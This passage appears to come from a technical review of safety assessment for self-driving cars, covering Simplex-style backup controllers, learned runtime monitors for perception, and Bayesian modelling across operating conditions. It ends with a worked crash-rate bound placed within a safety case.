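Some recent designs focus on protecting the checker from the software it checks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural controller in one isolated part of a computer, and a monitor and a simple backup controller in another. If the neural controller crashes, responds too late or comes under cyber-attack, the backup can still take over. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the backup prevented faults caused by the neural controller.

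The researchers' monitor needed a different switching rule for each machine. The pendulum's equations are simple enough that they could calculate the states from which the backup can recover, so the monitor switches to the backup before the pendulum leaves those states. The rover had no such equations, so they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. A city car is more like the rover. Both parts of the computer also share one chip, so isolating them in software doesn't remove every common cause of failure.

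*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it checks. The monitor and the component can both fail on the same input, but they won't necessarily do so. For example, a monitor can learn that an image full of glare is risky even if it can't detect the pedestrian in it.

One recent comparison of how well such monitors recognise dangerous errors is discouraging. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to use the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector would fail. One was their own, which learns human-readable rules, and another gave random answers. The percentages below come from their published rates for hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

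| Monitor | Hazardous errors caught | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that flags images at random catches about the same share of hazardous errors as the share of all images it flags. None of the trained monitors does much better. The neural network catches 85% of hazardous errors mainly because it flags more than three quarters of all images, and a car that handed over control that often would be useless. Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor could add little because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. But the rates imply only about 10 to 15 hazardous errors in the test, which is too few to rank the monitors.

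### Operating modes

Average figures can also mislead when the main channel and the checker are both weak in the same conditions. Suppose wet nights again make up 5% of driving. The main channel creates one hazard per 10 hours on wet nights and one per 1,000 hours otherwise, while the checker misses 20% of hazards on wet nights and 1% otherwise. Averaged over driving time, there are 0.006 hazards per hour and the checker misses 2%, and multiplying these gives 0.00012 accidents per hour. Calculating the accident rate separately for each condition and then averaging over driving time gives 0.001 per hour, nearly nine times as high, and almost all of these accidents happen on wet nights.

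Popov builds this distinction into Bayesian assessment. His "black-box" model uses a single accident probability for every mile. His "white-box" model gives each operating condition its own accident probability and share of driving, and treats both as uncertain. It multiplies the two for each condition and adds the results to get the overall accident probability. His contrived example of five cars, described earlier, shows that ignoring conditions can produce optimistic results, but not by how much for a real fleet.

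To keep the analysis simple, Popov assumes in the white-box model that learning about one condition gives no information about another. A million quiet motorway miles then provide no evidence about safety in the city at night. This assumption is cautious, but it discards evidence about faults that could occur anywhere, such as a planning error. The black-box model makes the opposite mistake by treating every mile as equally informative. An assessor who can't justify either extreme should calculate the results under both models and report the difference.

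*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) adds the car's components to a model of this type. It combines road hazards with imperfect perception and imperfect safety monitors to calculate the likelihood of a fatal accident across several operating conditions. The model can represent a monitor that is weak exactly where perception is weak, but the assessor needs evidence for many more probabilities.

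### Placing the bound in a safety case

A safety case divides a claim about the vehicle into smaller claims until each one has direct evidence. Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw theirs as a tree, with the collision target at the top, one branch for obstacle frequency and another for distance errors. Salako and Muhammad likewise intend their bounds to be sub-claims in a larger argument, alongside other evidence.

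Salvi and colleagues give a worked example that shows how much an estimated crash rate can depend on the assumed links between component errors and crashes. They put the object detector's missed-detection rate at 23% per image, after excluding the worst conditions. They assume that the self-driving car meets a stopped car every 500 m and that every missed detection causes a crash. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, this gives 0.0005 crashes per image, or about 18 an hour.

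Nobody would expect a real car to crash 18 times an hour. In the scenario, the tracking software drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more. If misses in successive images were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 1 in 800 million, and with 80 stopped cars an hour there would be roughly one crash in 10 million hours. If a car missed once is missed throughout the approach, there would again be 18 crashes an hour. Both calculations use the measured 23% miss rate, so which one applies depends entirely on how errors persist from one image to the next.

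Suppose the assessor wants to limit crashes in which the main channel makes an unsafe proposal and our alarm stays silent. The main channel has driven 3,000 hours without an unsafe proposal. Of the 100,000 checked decisions, 1,000 required an alarm, each in a separate encounter, and the alarm sounded every time.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without one | Whether reviewers would have noticed one |
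| The alarm misses less than 0.3% of them | 1,000 dangerous encounters, none missed | Whether the main channel's errors resemble these encounters |
| After an alarm, the fallback avoids the crash | Track tests and the proof of the safe distance | Whether the proof's assumptions hold on real roads |
| Other causes are covered elsewhere | Separate branches of the safety case | Whether the list of causes is complete |

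Multiplying the first two rows gives a bound of 0.000003 crashes per hour, or one per 10 million miles, with at least 90% confidence. If the 1,000 decisions had come from only 33 encounters of about 30 decisions each, the alarm might miss up to 9% of encounters, and the bound would be one crash per 340,000 miles, which is close to the crash rate of human-driven vehicles from all causes combined.

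The judgement in the second row is the weakest. Most of the 1,000 encounters probably came from ordinary traffic, such as another driver cutting in, rather than from errors by the main channel. Those errors may occur in the same conditions that make the alarm fail, and checking more ordinary encounters wouldn't reveal this. The assessor could get better evidence by collecting unsafe proposals that the main channel makes in simulation and on closed tracks, then testing the alarm on them.
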